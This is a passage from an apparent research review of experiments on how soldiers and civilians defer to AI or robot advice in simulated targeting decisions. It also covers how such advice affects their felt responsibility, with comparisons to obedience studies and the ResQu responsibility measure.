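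A second experiment, with 423 people online, gave similar results. Participants reversed 67.3 per cent of identifications and 66.7 per cent of decisions about force when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They reversed 67.9 per cent of identifications when the robot had a face and talked back, and nearly as many (65.1 per cent) when it was a plain device that showed its verdict in a text box. In both experiments, people reversed less often if they had first seen civilians than if they had first seen enemies, so the robot's disagreement was more likely to dissuade them from a strike than to persuade them to make one.

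Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the robot's advice did not deserve to be followed. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct one, as it did in roughly seven in ten of its objections in the first experiment. But the participants could not discover this, because nobody told them how they were scoring. A person who feels close to guessing should expect even a perfect adviser to disagree about half the time. The online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task above their own, at 3.78 against 2.85 out of 5. Giving way was reasonable given that belief, but they were mistaken to believe in the robot's skill without evidence.

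Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice about a moral choice rather than a fact. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in simulated operations. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. The cadets then read about an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean about six million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million. After their first choice, they read the adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. They chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

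Thirty cadets (48 per cent) shifted after the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30, 28 (93 per cent) shifted again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended where they had begun. Another six cadets shifted only after the second recommendation. Every change at that stage was towards sparing civilians.

Statements that they were simply obeying never made up more than 8 per cent of the cadets' written explanations, and one cadet in the robot group wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Tossell and colleagues infer that the cadets did not follow the advice blindly, but that it changed how they weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. The explanations are weak evidence for this, since people may not know what influenced them and have good reason to present a changed answer as their own.

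Dobos and colleagues found no detectable influence from simulated AI labels. They had 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy protect a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached the team or walked past it, and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. The rules allowed them to fire only on "positive identification of hostile intent". The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips were plain footage, while others had boxes and labels that imitated an object-recognition program and were sometimes wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often cadets made the correct decision.

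The labels may still have had an effect. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, as their format suggests, cadets decided correctly about 95 per cent of the time in the sharper clips of the gun-or-phone series, so correct labels had little room to improve their decisions. The estimated effect of correct labels in those clips was positive (0.44), but the standard error was nearly as large (0.39), so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

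### Could people check the advice?

The findings may disagree because only some participants could keep looking at the evidence. Holbrook's participants could not look at the symbol again, so when the robot contradicted them, they had only a fading memory to weigh against its judgment. The Australian cadets could see the stranger's hands throughout, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that they trusted what they saw more than the labels.

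Kahn and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. They had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible for a cadet to check the advice. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. Both rates are far below the reversal rates in Holbrook's experiments, although some of the gap arises because wrong advice sometimes matched a participant's wrong first answer, leaving nothing to reverse.

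Visibility may not be the whole explanation. Horowitz and Kahn gave an earlier version of the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, and made some rounds harder by allowing less time or hiding more of the aircraft. People changed their answers only about three percentage points more often in those rounds. But they had been right only slightly more than half the time in the practice rounds, so hiding a feature may have removed little information that they knew how to use.

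In the sharper Australian clips, on the same logistic reading, cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger held a camera. This implies that they shot most of the people with cameras. They misread evidence that was on the screen, and correct labels did not noticeably help.

How sure people feel may therefore matter more than what they can see. In Holbrook's first experiment, students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The researchers had tuned the task so that people would feel neither certain nor completely unsure. An Australian cadet who mistook a camera for a rifle may have felt certain, and so would have had no reason to consult a label. Looking harder could not have settled the dilemma that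 Tossell and colleagues set, because the cadets knew all the facts and disagreed about values.

If people defer to AI advice because they are uncertain, then advice changes decisions mostly when the operator knows least, which is also when she has the best excuse for following it. An operator who is confident and wrong is in the same position as the first officer, who would have fired without the machine.

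Christen and colleagues worry that people who supervise an AI will become "moral scapegoats" for errors they could hardly have spotted. To protect the operator's judgment, they propose that the human decide first and the AI object only if it detects a likely mistake. Holbrook's participants did decide first, and most of them gave way when the robot objected. An AI that objected only to clear mistakes would mislead people less often than one that objected at random, but deciding first was not enough to make Holbrook's participants keep a correct answer.

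### Warnings and the form of advice

Dobos and colleagues told their cadets that the labels might be wrong, and they think this warning may have led some cadets to ignore the labels. But Holbrook's robot also told participants that it was fallible and that the final decision was theirs, so a general warning alone cannot explain the difference between the two studies.

More specific information about an adviser does seem to affect soldiers in training. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. The cadets had more training and had also done better in practice (77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent), so it is unclear which made them more discerning. The researchers also surveyed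 the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

The three experiments also differed in how they presented the advice. The Australian labels named objects, and the cadet had to draw the conclusion. Holbrook's robot contradicted a decision the person had just announced, and did so again before the missile launch if the person had not changed it. Tossell's adviser recommended a particular outcome. A direct objection plausibly moves people more than a label does, but none of the studies compared the two. In the imagined strike on the tanker, the yellow box resembles the Australian labels, and the ranked list of aircraft is closer to a recommendation.

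### What the designs cannot separate

People may change their answer when asked the same question twice, even without advice, so measuring the effect of advice requires a control group that gets a second chance to answer but no advice. Neither Holbrook's nor Tossell's team had one. The rounds in which Holbrook's robot agreed are a partial substitute, since people almost never changed their minds in them, but the agreement itself may have made people more confident. Horowitz and Kahn included rounds without advice, as did Kahn and colleagues, but people could not change their answers in those rounds.

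Tossell and colleagues also gave every cadet the two recommendations in the same order. Most cadets leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the second recommendation matched their initial preference. The 93 per cent may therefore reflect the first recommendation's weak influence more than the second's persuasiveness. Reversing the order for another group would have helped to settle this. The study also cannot show whether three months of working together mattered, because no cadets received advice from a stranger. One cadet in the human group wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the study's name for the adviser.

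Dobos and colleagues found no effect. Their comparison was the cleanest of the three because they showed the same kinds of scene with and without labels, but their study had low statistical power.

The reported rates of algorithm aversion may also be too high. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. They counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number expected if they counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer. If so, in many of the "rejections" the participant and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine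 from confidence in one's own answer.

### Is it the AI, or any adviser?

Holbrook's participants had no human adviser for comparison, so their willingness to defer may have had little to do with AI. The identical rates in Tossell's two groups also suggest this, though with only 21 and 41 cadets, the study could have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. In Horowitz and Kahn's large sample, people switched slightly more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, and slightly less often when the adviser was poorly tested.

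Military personnel using more realistic software seem to prefer human advice. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a close replica of a real targeting system. Their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

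People can be averse to AI advice in this sense and still be heavily influenced by it, because aversion is measured against advice from a human. Software could persuade many people to approve a strike, but fewer than an officer would. For blame, it matters more how many people would have approved the strike with no recommendation, and comparing the two advisers doesn't show this.

### From simulated targets to real ones

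Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. No participant in any of these studies could kill anyone, and the American and Australian military participants were all cadets or trainee officers. Rest also matters, because tired participants in an undersea threat-detection task became more confident in their false alarms, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

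Real operators may also have less time. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza, faced with a list of 37,000 targets, had 20 seconds to check each one. If those reports are right, the soldiers had little chance to check, much like Holbrook's participants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of the software reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. In that case, the most important influence came earlier, when commanders decided how much doubt to tolerate, and experiments on individual approvals would not measure it.

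Fielded software also differs from these simulated advisers in its error rate. Holbrook's robot was no more accurate than chance, and the advice in the aircraft studies was also correct or incorrect at random. An armed force would be unlikely to keep such a system. But more accurate software may lead people to check it less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels may accept the next one more readily than any student accepted the robot's advice.

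We can learn almost nothing from these experiments about errors of omission, in which an operator misses something the AI failed to flag. Holbrook's robot gave a verdict on every target, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect such errors. The Australian clips came with or without labels, but Dobos and colleagues did not test whether cadets who had come to rely on labels would overlook an unlabelled gunman. In a real strike, an operator might miss the family beside the truck and would have no bad recommendation to blame.

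## Do soldiers feel less responsible when an AI advises on a strike?

An operator who takes a machine's advice may feel that the machine made part of the decision. To test this, psychologists at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels had cadets and officers play drone operators, with and without computer support. They then asked the participants how responsible they felt. In every version of the experiment, participants reported feeling less responsible when they had support. The size of the drop varied a good deal, possibly because the researchers asked the question in different ways.

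### The drone-operator task

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, tested the task on 31 third- and fourth-year cadets, who already knew the basics of the law of war. Each cadet saw a grid representing a radar display. Grey squares marked groups of ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of the trials a white square marked an enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill nearby allies, with a risk of 50 per cent in the squares next to the enemy, falling to 10 per cent five squares away.

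Suppose that 20 allies are three squares from the enemy, where an attack has a 30 per cent chance of killing each of them. It would kill an expected 20 × 0.30 = 6 allies, one more than would die if the cadet held fire. With ten allies two squares away, where the risk is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 10 × 0.40 = 4, and attacking loses fewer lives than holding fire. The researchers called these trials moral and mixed them with trials in which there was no enemy or no ally at risk. Cadets took an average of 4.6 seconds on the moral trials, about twice as long as when an attack carried no risk.

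Each cadet completed three blocks of 45 trials. In one block, the computer only marked the danger zone around the enemy. In another, it added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. In the remaining block, it recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever had the lower expected loss, without explaining how it had worked this out.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that added risks to civilians and infrastructure, and pictures of the outcome. Each of the 36 cadets and officers faced 180 decisions, with 15 seconds for half of them and 4 seconds for the rest. When the AI helped, it gave its recommendation after the participant had read the scenario but before the final decision.

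### How much responsibility people gave up

Both studies measured responsibility on a scale from −100 (none) to 100 (full). In the pilot, Salatino and colleagues found an average rating of 84.13 when the computer only marked the danger zone, 71.72 when it also showed the risk, and 58.62 when it made a recommendation. In their time-pressure study, ratings averaged 75.22 without AI and 69.11 with it. They averaged 73.26 when people had 15 seconds and 70.82 when they had 4.

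The differences in the time-pressure study were small. AI advice moved the average by about 3 per cent of the 200-point scale, and time pressure moved it by a little over 1 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant (p = .002 for the AI), which means that they were fairly consistent from person to person despite being small. Even with AI advice, the average participant felt much closer to fully responsible than to the middle of the scale.

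The pilot's drop of about 25 points was four times as large, probably in part because the cadets in the pilot rated their responsibility once at the end of each block, while the later participants rated it after every decision. A cadet who gives only three ratings can easily compare the blocks and may guess what the researchers expect, whereas someone who gives up to 180 may settle on a habitual number. The true change in feeling could therefore be larger than 6 points or smaller than 25.

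The averages may also hide differences between people, since more support may have made some feel much less responsible and had no effect on others. In the pilot, the standard error of the ratings rose from 3.0 with the basic display to 4.6 with risk information, a sign that cadets varied more in how responsible they felt when they had more support.

Participants rated every decision, including decisions not to attack. In the time-pressure study, they attacked in 96 per cent of the trials in which an attack was clearly justified, 60 per cent of the moral trials and 2 per cent of those in which an attack was clearly wrong. Roughly half of the ratings were therefore for decisions not to attack. If AI advice makes people feel less responsible mainly for killing, an average over all decisions would understate the effect.

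Salatino and colleagues report lower responsibility ratings under time pressure for trials with and without AI taken together. They suggest that haste lowers responsibility by making people rely on the machine, but their results do not show this, because they found no sign that haste mattered more when the AI was helping. People may instead feel less responsible for a decision they had no time to think through. That would be reasonable, since a person with four seconds has less control over the quality of a decision than one with fifteen.

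The pilot also casts doubt on the suggestion, in Cummings's account of the moral buffer, that operators feel less responsible because they defer to the machine as an authority. Ratings fell significantly when the computer only displayed the risk and left the cadet to decide what to do. They fell further when it made a recommendation, but the additional fall was not statistically significant (p = .065). In the imagined strike on the tanker, the analyst who sees a yellow box might feel some of the same relief from responsibility as the officer who sees a ranked list.

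### Binding in moral dilemmas

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, tested cadets with an aggressive AI adviser, a conservative one, and none. Binding was stronger in moral trials than in trials with an obvious answer. The cadets rated themselves less responsible with either AI than without one.

These two findings come from different comparisons. The AI lowered responsibility ratings, but the rise in binding came from the dilemma, so the findings don't show that the AI strengthens the feeling of having acted. In the growing-circle game, by contrast, working with the same partner program strengthened binding and lowered felt control.

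Operators felt less responsible with both AIs, including the one that advised holding back, which suggests that they weren't just looking for an excuse for killing. They may still have wanted an excuse, though, because holding fire can also lead to deaths.

The stronger binding in moral trials contradicts the pilot, where binding was weaker in moral trials (119 ms) than in trials with no ally at risk (147 ms) or no enemy (146 ms). Salatino and colleagues had expected stronger binding in moral trials, because an earlier study by Moretto and colleagues had linked moral situations to a stronger sense of agency. To explain the pilot result, they suggest that people distance themselves from actions that might end badly, but they also acknowledge that their program did not guarantee the same mix of short and long delays in each type of trial. If the moral trials had more long delays, participants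 would have given longer estimates and seemed to show weaker binding. Such chance differences should mostly cancel out over 31 people, unless the program gave everyone the same order. The later result deserves more weight, but two conflicting studies are not enough to settle how moral difficulty affects binding.

The pilot study found no significant difference in binding between the three levels of machine support. The cadets said they were less responsible, but their perception of time showed no sign of a weaker sense of agency.

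### Following bad advice

Salatino and colleagues found that cadets' decisions in the moral trials shifted with the advice of the aggressive or conservative AI. In the pilot, the share of attacks did not differ significantly between levels of support, but that measure could hardly have shown an effect. Of the pilot's 15 combinations of numbers and distances, attacking minimised expected losses in seven, restraint did so in seven, and one was a tie. A cadet who followed every recommendation would have attacked about half the time, and the cadets were already attacking in 54 per cent of moral trials. The share of choices that minimised expected losses is a better test. It was 94.1 per cent with the basic display, 92.6 per cent with risk information and 95.8 per cent with a recommendation, and only the difference between the last two was significant. The cadets were already good at the arithmetic,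 so the recommendations could improve their choices only a little.

In the time-pressure study, Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI on how often people attacked. This is also only weak evidence that people ignored the AI. Good advice would have matched their own choices most of the time, and, judging by the published statistics, the analysis of attacks covered only about 28 of the 36 participants.

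Plainly wrong advice makes a better test, because a person who follows it can't just be agreeing with it. In *Split-Second Decisions*, a later preprint, cadets and officers did a similar task in which the AI sometimes gave obviously bad advice about whether to bomb a position. They were more likely to make those wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them. Time pressure did not increase this tendency, although the researchers had expected it to.

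Participants again felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially when they had little time. But they appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake, which the preprint presents as a sign that people do not simply hand their responsibility over to it. If so, the moral buffer may be weakest when it would do the most harm, which is when the AI errs.

That reading needs care, because participants can respond to an obviously wrong suggestion in two ways. They can overrule it and feel fully responsible for deciding against advice, or follow it, see that it was wrong, and perhaps take the blame. If most people overrule the AI, their ratings could raise the average for such trials even if those who followed it felt no more responsible than before. The people who followed it matter most for credit and blame. The errors were also obvious, whereas the false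 label in the tanker strike was plausible, and an officer can hardly adjust her sense of responsibility to an error she hasn't noticed.

### Is advice like an order?

Soldiers are used to acting on other people's decisions. Emilie Caspar, who co-wrote the Brussels drone studies, has spent a decade measuring how it feels to do so. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), an experimenter either ordered volunteers to harm another volunteer or let them choose. In the experiment with painful shocks, their average estimate of the delay between key press and tone rose from 367 ms when they chose freely to 426 ms under orders, a sign of weaker binding.

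In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) recruited 36 women for an experiment with commanders, agents and victims, and paid five cents for each shock delivered. Participants rated their responsibility at 89 per cent on average when they acted as free agents and 41 per cent when they obeyed a commander. That change is more striking than the change in their estimates of the delay, which rose from 437 to 487 ms.

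Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, also studied people in a chain of command who neither decide nor act, but pass an order on. In the first of two experiments, participants rated their responsibility at 56 per cent on average when they only relayed the experimenter's order. When they decided for themselves, they rated it at 81 per cent if they told another person to give the shock and 82 per cent if they told a simple robot. The one-point difference was inconclusive, so this experiment does not support the group's 2021 finding, cited by Oimann and Salatino, that commanders feel more responsible when a robot carries out the order.

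To compare these figures with the drone studies, the table below converts all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| What changed | Study | Rating before | Rating after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives advice | Salatino and colleagues, time pressure | 88 | 85 | 3 |
| Computer shows the risk | Salatino and colleagues, pilot | 92 | 86 | 6 |
| Computer recommends a decision | Salatino and colleagues, pilot | 92 | 79 | 13 |
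| Person relays an order instead of deciding | Caspar and colleagues, 2022 | 81 | 56 | 25 |
| Person obeys an order instead of deciding | Caspar and colleagues, 2018 | 89 | 41 | 48 |

On these figures, obeying an order reduced felt responsibility by roughly four to sixteen times as much as an AI recommendation did. The comparison is rough because Caspar's volunteers were mostly students who hurt a real person for small sums of money, while Salatino's were soldiers who hurt nobody. The wording of the questions also differed, which matters because a person under orders can truthfully say that someone else made the decision. People in the time-pressure study rated their responsibility for their decision, whereas Caspar's participants rated how responsible they had felt in each role or for the outcome.

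Still, one would expect a large difference, because an order comes from someone with the authority to decide and leaves the subordinate only one permitted action, while advice leaves the choice open. In the delivery-drone experiment, people felt clearly less responsible only when the AI reduced their options to one, which also suggests that losing the choice reduces felt responsibility more than receiving help with it.

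Binding can't settle the question because it doesn't reliably change even when people follow direct orders. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) ran the shock experiment with 25 people in a brain scanner. Participants' average responsibility rating fell from 855 units when they chose to 316 when they obeyed orders, but average binding barely differed, at 73 ms and 74 ms respectively. The drone pilot showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with lower ratings and no detectable change in binding.

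In a real targeting cell, advice and orders can also arrive together. If a commander tells an officer to work through the software's list by noon, the officer may experience the next target as an order, even if the software labels it a recommendation. None of these experiments combined a machine's advice with a superior's order, and none gave the same people advice in some trials and orders in others. Until someone runs such experiments, the best reading is that AI advice lowers felt responsibility, as an order does, but by much less.

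### Rank and training

Soldiers might respond to machines differently from civilians because they have learned to act within a hierarchy. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 first-year cadets with 39 civilian students. Orders weakened binding, a measure of the sense of agency, in the civilians but made no reliable difference in the cadets, whose binding was already weak when they chose freely.

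Another experiment compared 28 first-year cadets with 27 privates and 30 newly trained officers, who had about five years of service. The privates' results resembled those of the first-year cadets, although the privates had served about as long as the officers. The officers showed stronger binding than the privates when choosing freely, and their own binding was weaker under orders than in free choice. Caspar and colleagues suggest that training people to answer for their decisions can restore a sense of agency that military life reduces. They acknowledge that this is tentative because they compared different people at one point in time. In free choice, the officers' binding was also not significantly stronger than the first-year cadets'.

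A later study suggests otherwise. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* (2025) describes a scanner experiment by Caspar's former collaborator Axel Cleeremans and others with 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians. Orders weakened binding overall, with no significant difference between the groups. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Cleeremans warns that these cadets were training to take responsibility, and that soldiers who merely carry out orders might respond differently.

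This matters for the drone studies because all their participants were officers or training to become officers. If their binding was already weak without the computer's help, that help could not have reduced it much further, which could explain the lack of an effect in the pilot. Training may also partly explain their high responsibility ratings, since officers learn to answer for their decisions. A private with a computerised rifle sight has had less of that training, so future officers' ratings are a poor guide to how responsible he would feel.

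Training might also affect how readily an operator overrules a machine. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, told 53 officer cadets and 56 civilians to give shocks to another person, but made clear they were free to refuse. The cadets refused less often, and when they refused a harmful order, they showed a weaker sense of agency than civilians who refused. This suggests a soldier may take less credit than a civilian for holding back, though refusing an experimenter is a bigger step than rejecting a suggestion on a screen.

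Obedience may not be the only reason for the cadets' behaviour. Each shock earned five cents. Civilians could keep the money, but cadets, who already received a state allowance, had to give it to a charity or association of their choice. Some cadets may have found it easier to hurt someone slightly for a good cause than for their own gain.

### Simulated deaths and real shocks

Nobody died or suffered in the drone studies. Salatino and colleagues concede that their radar screen was too schematic for cadets to picture the situation properly and did not show victims as individuals, and that cadets never learned how many people their decision had killed in the scenario. The later pictures of outcomes only made the task more vivid.

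Limited evidence suggests that people attack more freely in such a task than experienced officers would advise. For *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers reviewed 55 difficult scenarios, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would have attacked. The officers chose to attack 20 per cent of the time. If the 36 people in the time-pressure study faced the same dilemmas, they attacked three times as often as the officers. Their youth and inexperience could explain this as much as the absence of real victims.

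Participants in Caspar's experiments followed human orders, with no AI advising them. They caused real pain, or believed they did, but it was mild and the victim had agreed to it. The studies that did involve AI used only imaginary deaths. A study in which an AI advised participants to shock a consenting volunteer would be feasible and would come closer to the question.

The evidence also depends heavily on one network of researchers. Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue wrote the pilot and both 2025 papers, and Caspar or her regular collaborators ran all the studies of orders described here. Their military participants came from Belgium, mostly from a single academy. An independent American team, Tossell and colleagues, also found that advice changed cadets' moral choices, but this supports only the findings about decisions. Researchers who did not design the task still need to test the fall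 in soldiers' responsibility ratings.

Real deaths could change the results in either direction. An officer who learns that she has killed a tanker driver may feel far more responsible than any cadet who saw a picture of an explosion, whatever the software recommended. But she would also have a much stronger motive to put some of the blame on the machine. Participants in the experiments faced no consequences for taking full responsibility, so we can't tell from their ratings which effect would be stronger.

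## Do people judge their own share correctly, in success and in failure?

The cadets who rated themselves less responsible with an AI may have been disowning responsibility that was still theirs, or they may have correctly recognized that the AI had done part of the work. Judging whether their ratings were accurate requires a separate estimate of how much each cadet contributed.

### Calculating the operator's share

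Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed such an estimate. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, reason that an operator contributes little if anyone who sees the machine's output can already tell what she will do. They measure this with entropy, a number for how uncertain something is. An even choice between attacking and holding fire has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of 0. The operator's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about her action that remains for someone who knows the machine's output:

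share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

Here X is the operator's action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the entropy of the action, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known.

Suppose an operator attacks half the trucks she sees, so that H(X) is 1 bit, and the machine labels half of them as missile launchers. If her action matches the label 90 per cent of the time, whichever label it is, the calculation is:

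share = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

If the operator matches the machine's label 98 per cent of the time, her share is about 0.14. If she overrules it on one truck in ten, her share is still below 0.5. If she matches it only half the time, the label does not predict her action and her share is 1.

Douer and Meyer calculate H(X|Y) from data as H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the action and the output taken together. Their follow-up, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), misprints this as H(X,Y) − H(X), which measures the uncertainty about the machine's output once the operator's action is known. The two formulas give the same result in the example above, where H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. But if the machine labels eight trucks in ten as launchers and the operator attacks five of those eight and no others, her share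 is 0.76 by the correct formula and 0.49 by the misprinted one. The misprint does not seem to have affected their results. The published settings for one of their conditions give a share of 0.73 by the correct formula and 0.48 by the other, and they report 73 per cent.

Douer and Meyer first applied the measure to an imaginary weapon that finds and classifies targets, while a human makes the final decision on each one. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is and weighs mistakes as its designers do. Her share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as she is, on a standard statistical scale, at telling targets from other objects. Her share is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it, although the model ignores time pressure. In the extreme case, an operator in a closed room who authorises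 a shot whenever a light comes on has a share of zero, even though she approves every shot.

The measure counts all agreement as the machine's contribution, even when the machine had no influence. Suppose the operator never looks at the labels, but she and the machine each judge 99 per cent of trucks correctly and make unrelated errors. They will agree on about 98 per cent of trucks, so her share is again 0.14. An operator who tosses a coin for every truck has a share of 1. The measure therefore shows how much an operator's decisions differ from what the machine's output would predict, not how far the machine swayed her or how carefully she judged.

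### Calculated, measured and felt shares

In their follow-up, Douer and Meyer compared this calculation with what people did and felt. They had 60 students play quality inspectors in a factory. Rectangles on a screen stood for products, and the defective ones were longer on average. A red or green signal showed how a machine had classified each product. For half the students, the lengths of good and defective products overlapped more, which made the task harder. Every student worked with two machines, one that was right 69 per cent of the time and one that was right 87 per cent of the time.

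In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard version with two equally sensitive machines. One was set to balance missed defects against false alarms as the students did. The other missed almost no defects but raised many false alarms.

| Person's own ability | Machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) | "A human remains responsible" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
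| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Low | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| High | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Low (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Low (second experiment) | Good, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The calculated share is the share a perfectly rational person would have had, and the measured share comes from the students' actual choices. Across the six rows, measured shares rose with calculated ones (r = 0.98), and felt contribution rose with measured shares (r = 0.94). Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own contribution quite accurately.

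These correlations show that people knew when they were contributing more, but not that they knew how much. A correlation of 0.98 is compatible with a measured share of 46 per cent in a condition where the calculated share was 12 per cent. In that condition, students with low ability overrated themselves, overruled a good machine too often, and would have done better simply to obey it. The researchers also normalised the felt and measured scores before comparing them, which can hide a general tendency to claim too much or too little.

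The students' sense of their own share depended more on how good the machine seemed than on how much they had actually contributed. They rated the ability of the machine with many false alarms at 3.6 out of 7 and that of the other machine at 5.9, although both were equally good at telling defective products from sound ones. An image analyst might likewise feel that she contributes less after hearing that new software is excellent, even if she goes on working as before. Like the students, she sorts ambiguous objects with a machine's help. But the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, while an analyst may never find out, so her sense of her own share could easily be less accurate than theirs.

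### A share of the cause and a share of the blame

Douer and Meyer's measure covers only causal responsibility, not moral responsibility. They note that an operator's duties and legal liability may be far greater than her causal share. They see this mismatch as a reason to calculate the share, since it can show that an organisation is preparing to blame someone for results she hardly influences. They add that the share is an average over many decisions and cannot settle who was responsible for a single past event.

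The students seem to have drawn a similar distinction. Their "felt contribution" scores came from questions about how much they had relied on the machine, not about responsibility. The last column of the table shows how far they agreed that a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Average agreement never fell below the midpoint of the scale, even where felt contribution was only 2.3. The responsibility question was about people in general and the contribution questions were about the student, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but people can apparently hold someone responsible without feeling that the person contributed much.

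Douer and Meyer's formula does not show why an officer's share is small. Her share may be small because the software is far better than she is, which may excuse her, or because she has stopped checking its output, which is a breach of duty. The formula can give the same result in both cases because it uses only her actions and the machine's outputs.

For single events, Douer and Meyer describe a different model, in which a person's causal responsibility is 1 ÷ (N + 1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice became decisive. In the imagined strike on the tanker, the analyst and the officer could each have stopped the attack, so N is 0 and both score 1. If two analysts had accepted the label and one acceptance had been enough for the attack to proceed, each analyst would score 1/2. An officer could therefore have a share of 0.14 over a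 year's work but full causal responsibility for the death of the tanker's driver.

### Taking credit for the machine's help

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, tested what happens when a machine makes a person look more skilful, which the experiments above did not. They had 17 students steer a moving dot into a box as fast as they could. Each key press turned the dot after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 ms. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer silently ignored any command that would have turned it away from the box.

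The computer dropped 31.5 per cent of the students' commands at the shortest delay, 43.5 per cent at the middle one and 50.4 per cent at the longest, and only one student noticed. At the two longer delays, the students finished faster with this help and rated their control of the dot higher, even though fewer of their commands took effect. Wen and colleagues' statistical model suggests that the help increased the students' sense of control only by improving their performance. The researchers argue that when people can't easily match their actions to the results, they infer from success that they must have been in control.

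With a delay of 100 ms, the help made no difference to how much control students felt. Wen and colleagues think this is because students could follow the effect of each press, so they didn't need to judge their control by their success. But the help did not significantly improve performance at that delay either, so there was little extra success to take credit for. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

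The result seems to conflict with the robot-arm study, in which people felt less in control as the program's share rose, even though the arm took a more direct path. One difference is that the robot arm moved in directions the person hadn't chosen, whereas Wen's computer only left out bad commands, which is much harder to notice. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (2022) reported a similar effect: people felt more in control of an object that automation was steering if the object also reacted to their own actions.

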